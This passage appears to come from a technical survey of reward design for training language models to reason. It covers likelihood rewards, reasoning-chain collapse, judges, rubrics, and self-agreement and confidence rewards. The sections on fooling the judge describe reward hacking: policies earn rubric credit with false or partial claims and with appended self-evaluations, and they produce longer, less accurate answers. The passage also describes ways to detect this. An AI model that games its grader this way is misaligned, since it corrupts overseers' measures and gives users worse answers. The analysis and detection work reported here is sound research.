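These are the results for Llama on MATH. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it picks the most likely token at every step, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it draws each token according to that token's probability.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
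| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average per-token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.3 | 303 |

All five rewards give nearly the same greedy accuracy. Likelihood rewards have a small lead here, but not in every setting. On DeepScaleR, Qwen scored 38.3% with the right-or-wrong reward and 37.9% with the log-probability reward. On MATH, with four chains per question instead of 32, Llama scored 42.1% with the right-or-wrong reward and 40.6% with the log-probability reward.

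The larger differences are in sampled accuracy and perplexity, and they follow from the shape of the rewards. Suppose the model's reasoning leaves two candidate answers, and the first is the reference answer 70% of the time. The average log-probability reward is highest when the model gives the candidates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the average probability reward is highest when it gives the first a probability of 1. With greedy decoding, both models are right 70% of the time. With sampling, the confident model is still right 70% of the time, but the hedging model is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. However, the hedging model has a perplexity of 1.8, compared with about 8 for a model that gives the first candidate a probability of 99.9%.

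A designer who trains with log-probability rewards should decode greedily when the goal is one correct answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no clear difference between the plain log-probability reward and JEPO under greedy decoding, and they suspect that sampling explains why the plain reward did poorly on MATH in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

### Long answers: the chain disappears

On proofs and general instructions, the same rewards gave these results for Llama:

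| Training | Proofs: log-probability per token | Proofs: chain length | Instructions: log-probability per token | Instructions: chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2871 | 474 | −1.3493 | 134 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.1127 | 5 | −0.9381 | 5 |
| Log-probability | −1.1124 | 9 | −0.9397 | 14 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | −1.1175 | 9 | −0.9449 | 14 |
| Average per-token probability | −1.1157 | 9 | −0.9513 | 9 |
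| JEPO | −1.1104 | 34 | −0.9443 | 15 |
| Probability | −1.2859 | 470 | −1.5772 | 59 |

On proofs, the log-probability reward only matches supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning chain shrinks from 474 tokens to nine. These lengths include five tokens of formatting that are present even when the model writes no chain, so about four tokens of text remain. Qwen also only matches supervised fine-tuning on proofs, and its chains shrink from 226 tokens to five, the length of the formatting alone. In this reasoning collapse, the policy stops reasoning before it answers, so training has in effect reproduced supervised fine-tuning with more compute.

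Models learned nothing from the probability reward on proofs, because every proof has a negligible probability after any chain of thought. On instructions, the reward made Llama worse, perhaps because only the shortest answers had probabilities large enough to affect training.

Averaging the token probabilities avoids vanishing rewards but leads to the same collapse, so the logarithm is not the only cause. On proofs, Llama trained with JEPO kept a slightly longer chain of thought and scored slightly better than it did with supervised fine-tuning, but Qwen trained with JEPO scored slightly worse.

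All these figures measure how well the trained models predict the reference text. Nobody graded the proofs they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether collapse made the models better or worse at proving theorems.

### Why shorter chains win

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models. They generated 1,000 chains for each of 100 questions and measured the correlation between chain length and the log-probability of the reference answer. For proofs, the correlation was close to zero and slightly positive when all chains were pooled, but clearly negative on average within individual questions.

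The two results can differ because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy writes two chains for each of two theorems:

| Theorem | Chain length | Log-probability of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | −100 |
| A | 500 | −110 |
| B | 100 | −120 |
| B | 300 | −130 |

For each theorem, the shorter chain scores higher by 10, even though longer chains tend to score higher when both theorems are pooled, with a correlation of about +0.3. A group advantage compares only chains for the same question, so training would favour the shorter chain for both theorems.

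On MATH, the correlation within questions was also negative for log-probabilities, and the chains became shorter early in training before recovering. For probabilities, the correlation was slightly positive, and the chains did not become shorter early in training.

The starting models also predicted the reference answer better when it came straight after the question than when a chain stood in between. Under an advantage-style reward, the average chain's improvement over the no-reasoning baseline would therefore be negative. Subtracting that baseline would not have prevented the collapse, because it cancels within the group. Clipping the improvement at zero, as RLPR does, might have prevented it, because a harmful long chain and an empty one would then both score zero and training would not favor the empty one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out this clipping when they tested the average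 per-token probability.

Collapse is also hard to reverse. Once every chain consists of the same few tokens, all the chains in a group get nearly the same reward, so the group advantage falls to zero and only the imitation term still changes the model. The policy would have to write a long, helpful chain by chance before training could reinforce one.

### Three repairs that kept the chain but not the benefit

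The simplest repair is to charge the policy for short chains. Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a second reward,

$$R_{\text{length}} = r \cdot \min(|z| - \ell_0,\, 0)$$

where $|z|$ is the length of the chain and $\ell_0$ is a threshold between 100 and 500 tokens. They set $r$ to roughly cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its chains in the first 40 steps. If the reward had risen by 40 while the chains lost 400 tokens, for example, $r$ would be 0.1, and a chain 100 tokens below the threshold would lose 10.

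The penalty kept the chains long, but the reference answers became less probable as the threshold rose. Penalizing empty chains doesn't make long ones useful, so the policy keeps writing text that interferes with the answer.

A stronger drift penalty had the same effect. It keeps the policy close to the starting model, which writes long chains of thought but predicts proofs poorly after them.

The third repair, a warm start, addressed that weakness by teaching the model to predict answers after a chain of thought without changing how it wrote chains. The researchers collected chains from the starting model, placed each between its question and the reference answer, and fine-tuned the model on the answer tokens alone. They then began reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model.

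With the warm start, the chains still became shorter, but they settled at 100 to 200 tokens. This supports the idea that an unfamiliar chain distracts the model at first. Perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning but did not beat it with the same amount of compute. The warm start therefore removed much of the harm from having a chain, but the chain brought no measurable benefit.

### JEPO with longer training

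Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs from the same source. Their training differed in several ways:

| | Collapse experiments | JEPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Proofs | about 50,000 | 58,088, including a 10% test set |
| Questions per update | 8 | 128 for 8B, 64 for 70B |
| Chains per question | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
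| Drift penalty | none in the main runs | 0.001 |

They also trained about ten times as long, by Kwiatkowski and colleagues' estimate. At both model sizes, JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data, and it levelled off at a better score. JEPO uses more compute per pass because it writes four chains for every proof. But supervised fine-tuning had levelled off too, so extra compute alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

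It is less clear that the reasoning explains JEPO's lead. When Tang and colleagues reduced the weight of the imitation term to 0.01 in the 70B model, progress was much slower, and when they removed the term, the score levelled off at a worse value. Most of the learning therefore depended on imitation. JEPO also shows the model each proof after several different chains, and this variety might reduce overfitting even if the chains contained no useful argument. Tang and colleagues do not report chain lengths for the proof runs. A direct test would be to rescore the proofs after chains taken from other theorems. If JEPO's lead survived, the content of the chains would not be responsible.

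Another of their experiments shows why likelihood alone is a weak measure of success. They trained the 70B model on about 22,000 mathematics questions. At least 40% of these had answers that their checking program could not verify, such as a whole inequality with its conditions. They compared three methods: reinforcement learning with the checker, JEPO, and a combination that used JEPO whenever none of the four sampled answers passed the check.

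For evaluation, a judge reviewed the answers the checker had rejected and decided by a majority of five votes. On this measure, JEPO and the combination improved faster than the checker-based method and finished slightly ahead, especially on questions the checker could not handle. The checker-based method also became more accurate, but it did not make the test set's reference answers more probable. A model can thus improve at answering without getting better at predicting the reference wording. The reverse may also happen, so JEPO's lead on proofs does not yet show that its proofs are better.

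### Collapse on yes-or-no judgements

Reasoning collapse can also happen without long answers or likelihood rewards. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained models on four moderation and quality tasks from Netflix. Each task asks for a yes-or-no judgment under an internal guideline, such as whether a user's query is sensitive or a response is relevant. The reward was 1 if the model's label matched a human annotator's and 0 otherwise. After about 70 training steps, the responses abruptly became shorter.

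The effect on quality depended on the model. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". All the models write a chain of thought before answering.

| Task | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive queries | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Sensitive responses | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.520 | 0.493 |
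| Quality of response text | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.558 |
| Relevance of suggested title | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.519 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's heavy training in mathematics, which they think left it with a rigid style of reasoning that doesn't suit human judgements. That is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish it. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation gave the same pattern, so that division is not the cause.

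The result for sensitive queries is the most relevant to long answers. Before training, reasoning raised Qwen's score from 0.748 to 0.805. Training then cut the average chain from about 300 tokens to 170, and the score fell to 0.749, about what it was without reasoning. Training can therefore remove reasoning that works, so a collapse in chain length doesn't prove that a task needs no reasoning.

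Dong and colleagues tried three length rewards to stop this:

| Reward added for length | Score on sensitive queries | Chain length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Grows with length, no limit | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below 1,000 tokens | 0.760 | about 990 |
| Bonus up to 1,000 tokens, only if the label is correct | 0.851 | about 980 |

With no limit, the policy wrote nonsense until it ran out of space. The penalty, which has the same form as the one that failed on proofs, produced coherent filler followed by a guess. The conditional bonus worked. It adds 0.0002 per token to the reward for a correct answer, so a correct label earns about 1.03 after 170 tokens and 1.20 after 980, while a wrong label earns nothing at any length. It still rewards padding before an easy answer, but the higher score suggests that at least some of the extra text was useful.

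Proofs have no label marking them correct, so the bonus cannot depend on one. A designer could instead give the bonus only when a chain of thought makes the reference answer more probable than the no-reasoning baseline does. This is untested and would need a warm start, because few chains would qualify early in training.

### Why reasoning brought no gain on proofs

A negative correlation with length explains how the collapse begins, but not why longer chains never became good enough to reverse it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider poor credit assignment and hidden computation as explanations. Another possible explanation is that these tasks don't need written reasoning.

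**Poor credit assignment** is one possible obstacle. Every token in a chain receives the same reward, so the useful steps in a long chain are hard to identify. If this were the obstacle, long chains would improve slowly and eventually catch up, and a penalty that kept them long should help, but the penalties didn't help. Chain length also can't explain the difference between proofs and MATH, because Qwen's chains began at 226 tokens on proofs and 222 on MATH. On MATH they recovered, even with only four chains per question.

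The noise may instead come from the long answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model asked to revise a paragraph after reviewers' comments. One reasoning chain correctly worked out that a section had moved, and another gave up. The plain likelihood score was higher for the chain that gave up, mainly because the better chain made a single token, the digit "2", less probable. If such noise is the problem, larger batches, longer training and more weight on the tokens that depend on reasoning should all help. JEPO's results fit the first two predictions, and the gains from R3's token weighting fit the third. Longer chains may make the problem worse, because likelihood rewards separate good chains from bad ones less clearly as the chains grow, according to *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

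There may also have been little good reasoning to reinforce. The Llama model trained with the probability reward still wrote 470-token chains on proofs, but averaging the proof's probability over 32 of these chains instead of using one raised the log-probability per token by only 0.0009, or about 0.4 for a 400-token proof. On MATH, the same averaging raised it by 0.65. If a few of the proof chains had been much better than the rest, they would have raised the average far more, so the 3B model's chains seem to have been nearly interchangeable as preparation for a proof. Larger models may write more varied and useful chains, which would be another reason for JEPO's better results at 8B and 70B.

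A model computes in its internal layers for every token it processes, so a long answer gives it many opportunities to work things out without writing them down, while an answer such as "8/5" gives it almost none. A reference proof also contains written reasoning of its own. When the model is scored on the second half of the proof, it has already read the first half, so a chain of thought that found the same argument adds little to the likelihood.

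If this explanation is right, the benefit of a chain should shrink gradually as answers get longer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest building datasets with answers of intermediate length to look for such a transition. MATH would be a convenient source because it comes with full solutions. For the same questions, a researcher could use the final answer alone as the reference, then the last line, the last half and the whole solution. Chains should in that case also help most with the opening of a proof, before the reference text reveals the approach. But hidden computation can't be the only cause of collapse, because Qwen's reasoning also collapsed when the answer was a single "yes" or "no".

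**No need for written reasoning.** If a task gained nothing from a chain of thought, no reward could make reasoning pay. Evidence from creative writing counts against this as a general explanation. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained Qwen2.5 models to write poems, using human poems as reference answers. They compared likelihood rewards with a learned critic, which reads a human poem and the model's poem and tries to tell which is which. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its poem as the human one. GPT-5 graded the poems, while a verifier checked the answers to a separate set of mathematics problems. These are the results for the 7B model:

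| Training | Poetry score, out of 100 | Wins against the human poem | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 1.2% | 44.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.4 | 5.9% | 42.3% |
| Better of two likelihood rewards | 55.4 | 3.9% | 49.3% |
| Learned critic | 77.3 | 25.0% | 57.5% |

The likelihood reward beat supervised fine-tuning on mathematics but hardly improved the poems. When the reward came from the critic instead, the model began to plan themes and style before writing, and its poems improved. The comparison doesn't show how much the planning contributed, because the critic's reward also trains the poem itself.

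Likelihood rewards can also work on long texts. Gurung and Lapata used them to reward plans for story chapters, and human readers preferred the resulting chapters. Reasoning is useful in their task because the plan has to bring together material from a long story. But a reasoning chain can stay long and still lose its content. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that training with the same reward produced highly repetitive chains, in which the policy gave generic writing advice instead of reasoning about the story.

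## Rewarding with judges, rubrics and the model's own agreement

A likelihood reward works poorly when the reference answer is one of many good ones, and it can't be used without a reference. A judge grades what the policy writes, as the critic that improved the poems did, so the wording of the reference matters less. A judge can also grade without a reference, using either a general instruction or a rubric. A cheaper alternative replaces the judge's grade with a reward for agreeing with itself or for being confident.

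### Judging answers singly or against each other

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), the Principia study from Meta's FAIR laboratory, describes the main forms of judge reward. In the simplest, the judge reads a question and one answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a score, which is the only part the training program uses. If a reference answer exists, the prompt can include it, and the judge then decides whether the two answers agree. In the pairwise form, the judge scores two answers side by side, and an answer's reward is its average score over all its comparisons. The program shows each pair in both orders because judges can favor an answer for its position.

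Comparisons cost more but separate similar answers better. A judge that scores answers one at a time might give four decent paragraphs 7 out of 10 each, which makes every group advantage zero. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real user prompts, with Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge. The scores are win rates against a fixed baseline on two tests of general instructions, with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 choosing the winner:

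| How the judge scored eight answers | Judgments | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One at a time | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Each against one randomly chosen answer | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Judging all pairs of answers beat judging single answers on every test, but required seven times as many judgments. A 1.7B model could therefore improve somewhat by grading its own answers, though two larger models, not human readers, judged the improvement.

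### How good the judge has to be

The Principia training set contains 248,000 problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. Each problem has a definite answer, but programs often fail to detect that two expressions are equivalent. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these problems with three different verifiers and repeated the experiment on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers. The last two columns show average accuracy on mathematics and science tests.

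| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | After DeepScaleR | After Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Rule-based program | 6.0% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 82.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 95.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The agreement figures come from 168 answers on which the program and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, so they make the program look worse than it usually is. The 1.5B verifier agreed with people on more than four-fifths of these difficult cases, yet training with it left the model worse than before. An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers understates the harm a verifier can do in training, because the model learns to produce whichever wrong answers the verifier accepts.

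This suggests training the judge on the mistakes the policy makes. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they wanted to improve, and had GPT-OSS-120B label each as correct or incorrect. They trained a 32B judge with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. They then used this judge to reward the policy on 3,000 mathematics questions without reference answers. For comparison, they trained two more judges on answers from other models and tried several judges without special training.

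| Source of the reward | Average on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Best reward model that scores without reasoning | 36.1% |
| The 1.7B policy itself, prompted | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
| 32B judge, prompted | 41.9% |
| 32B judge trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% |
| 32B judge trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| 32B judge trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% |

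Training on another model's answers made the judge more accurate on that model's answers but no more useful to this policy. The judge trained on the policy's own answers has a less secure lead than the table suggests, because more than half of its lead over each of the other 32B judges comes from a single competition, HMMT24. The policy also generated all of those answers before its own training began, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge should keep learning as the policy changes.

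The judge also has to be more capable than the policy. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 1.7B model to judge its own answers, the policy reached 37.8%, slightly less than when they only prompted it to judge them.

Showing reference answers to the prompted 32B judge raised its accuracy by 16 points, but the best policy trained with them scored 43.2%, about the same as the best policy trained without them. Reference answers mattered much more in medicine. A strong judge can often work out a mathematical answer for itself, but not a medical guideline it has never seen.

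### Writing and scoring a rubric

A rubric splits a single overall score into criteria that are each easier to check and that show what earned the score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with the reference answer as a guide. They asked for 7 to 20 items per rubric and got an average of 7.5. The items should reflect expert knowledge, cover the aspects of quality, including likely mistakes, and weight facts above style. Each item should also make sense on its own, so that a judge can check it without knowing the subject.

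One of their questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and what part is played by polarity, emulsifiers and $K_{sp}$, a constant that describes how far an ionic compound dissolves. The reference answer is one sentence, which says that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. An answer to grade might be: "Boric acid dissolves better in ethanol, because ethanol is polar and benzene is not. Its higher $K_{sp}$ in ethanol proves this." Four items from the rubric, slightly reworded, are enough to score it:

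| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains this by the polarity of the solvents | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains, with an example, how an emulsifier affects solubility | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound governed by $K_{sp}$ | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

With $c_j = 1$ for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is the share of the total weight that it earns:

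$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{1.0 + 1.0}{3.6} \approx 0.56$$

Deleting the sentence about $K_{sp}$ would raise the reward to 0.81, and adding a correct sentence about emulsifiers instead would raise it to 0.75, so the weights determine which improvement training favors. The reference answer would score only 0.53 because it explains nothing, though it avoids the pitfall by not mentioning $K_{sp}$. A likelihood reward would train the policy to predict this one-sentence answer, whereas the rubric rewards the explanation that the questioner wanted.

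Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including its categories, and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall. Explicit aggregation is easier to inspect because the designer can see which criterion an answer failed, but someone has to choose the weights.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric results here use implicit aggregation.

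| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and using both added another four points. The weakest rubric tested by Gunjal and colleagues beat judging against a reference answer by 0.3 points, which is too small a lead to support their claim that it is clearly better. Rubrics written by a model did as well as those written by physicians, which matters for cost.

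The details of rubric design mattered less. In a separate test, the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Rubrics helped small judges most. Across judges of different sizes, policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% when trained with rubrics, and between 22.0% and 25.4% when trained with plain scores.

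In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test answers, so the policy may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice. In relative terms, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on plain judge scores by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

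Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes a project that used rubrics to penalize spurious steps in mathematical arguments that reach the right answer.

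### Fooling the judge

Adding "Soap is an emulsifier that turns benzene into a polar solvent" to the answer about boric acid could raise its score by 0.19. The claim is false, but a judge that only checks for a mention of emulsifiers would give credit for it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found many such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

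At regular checkpoints, they computed the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. HealthBench scores for the medical runs were consistent with this. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

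Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might therefore help with any judge. The emulsifier criterion above is compound because it requires both an explanation and an example.

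Policies can also exploit the format of the grading. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fooled rubric judges by adding long evaluations of their own answers. The earlier researchers proposed extra criteria to penalize such additions.

### Satisfying the rubric with a worse answer

A perfect judge would not solve the whole problem, because a rubric can leave out things that matter. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the starting model with answers from the model trained by the stronger judge. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The changes in the panel's scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

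| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. Nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a bad answer, though it is easy to list what a good one should contain. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, more of which were incorrect.

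The panel consists of language models, which may be biased against long answers, and each configuration was trained only once. But a fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss than a fall in conciseness. The obvious remedy is to add more pitfalls, but pitfalls made no difference in the earlier result, which suggests that those written by language models are too generic to catch the mistakes a policy actually makes.

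A stronger judge, the best-supported remedy, cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It doesn't remove the problem, so it also helps to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes an answer $o$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and the program then measures how probable that answer is with and without the rubric:

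$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|o|}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. In all four main runs, the average gap followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The timing is more useful than the correlation, since two rising curves correlate easily. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end, so it didn't show when to stop training.

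Another way to detect gaming is to compare two judges throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from a different model family. A judge that is consistently too generous produces a constant gap between their scores, so only a widening gap indicates that the policy is exploiting the training judge. The paper's remedy is to drop criteria from the rubric during training, which should make it harder for the policy to tailor answers to particular criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment that plants known biases in the judge. Researchers can then see when a policy discovers a bias and test whether an automated monitor detects this in the training logs.

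### Rewarding answers that agree in meaning

With agreement rewards, the policy answers the same question several times, and the most common answer gets the highest reward. This requires neither a reference answer nor a judgment of quality. EMPO, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, groups answers by meaning, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, and an answer's reward is its group's share of the samples.

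The puzzle about the bat and the ball, where the ball costs 5 cents but 10 is the tempting answer, shows the danger. Twelve samples might divide like this:

| Answer | Samples | Reward | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (wrong) | 8 | 0.67 | +0.15 |
| 5 cents (right) | 3 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| 55 cents (wrong) | 1 | 0.08 | −0.43 |

Training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, and each round strengthens the majority for the next. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for a closely related reward, which is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty on drift from the previous round's policy. If training fully optimized the reward in each round, the new probability would be

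$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the puzzle would develop as follows:

| Round | 10 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 67% | 25% |
| 1 | 84% | 12% |
| 2 | 94% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% |

Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way. Once all the samples agree, the group advantage is zero, so training on that question stops and the model is left with the wrong answer.

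EMPO skips questions on which the sampled answers nearly all agree or differ too widely. It measures this by the entropy of the groups of answers, which ranges from 0 when all twelve answers agree to 2.48 when all twelve differ. The puzzle's entropy is 0.82. A filter for moderate uncertainty would probably keep this question, because it measures how much the answers disagree, not whether they are wrong.

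Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from NaturalReasoning, the dataset that contains the question about flow in a tube. A 1.5B model decided which answers meant the same. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed as follows:

| Model | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.1% | 32.7% |
| Base model with five worked examples in the prompt | 46.8% | 51.4% |
| EMPO | 50.1% | 58.8% |
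| Right-or-wrong reward using reference answers | 54.5% | 59.6% |

Much of the apparent gain is available without training, since five worked examples in the prompt bring the 7B model within about three points of EMPO. The 14B result is more impressive, because EMPO beats prompting with examples by more than seven points and trails training with reference answers by less than one.

The questions were free-form, but the program compared only the model's short, boxed final answers. Whole paragraphs would be much harder to group. Two good explanations of turbulence, for example, rarely imply each other completely, because each includes details that the other omits. If all twelve responses formed separate groups, each would get the same reward of 1/12 and the policy would learn nothing. A looser test of agreement would avoid that, but it might group a correct explanation with a subtly wrong one.

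### Rewarding confidence

RENT avoids grouping altogether. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward the policy for being sure of each token it writes. The reward is the average entropy of the next-token distributions with the sign reversed:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. A token contributes −0.69 if the policy had two equally likely candidates for it, and −0.06 if their probabilities were 99% and 1%. The policy has already computed these probabilities, so the reward takes almost no extra compute, and it applies to any kind of text.

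RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.0% to 27.0%. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correct formatting alone, as a control, and it reached 15.6%. But they trained and tested on the same questions, without using the answers, because they wanted to adapt a model to a particular test. Only GSM8K had separate training questions, and there RENT scored within one point of the formatting reward for five of the six models. The exception, Mistral 7B, scored 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the formatting reward.

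RENT also beat majority voting on average, by 57.7% to 55.9%, but the two methods were level on four of the five tests. The whole difference comes from the fifth, AIME, which has 30 questions. None of the tests requires a long answer, so it is unclear whether rewarding confidence would improve essays. It could easily make them worse, because the most predictable wording is often bland.

### When self-training collapses

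He and colleagues compared five agreement and confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority voting at first improved the model as fast as training with known answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the batch size, the number of samples, the temperature and the drift penalty only delayed the fall, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

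The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from a uniform one. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy, as RENT does, led to repetition, because a model can predict a repeated phrase with near certainty.

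With majority voting, training for 600 steps stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The policy trained on 32 problems also drifted half as far from the starting model as the one trained on 512. Stability on small training sets may be why RENT did well on test sets with a few dozen questions, although He and colleagues varied the size only for majority voting.

Wrong majority labels only partly explain the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), removing these labels stabilized training, which suggests that they cause the collapse. But when He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, it still improved on other mathematics tests.

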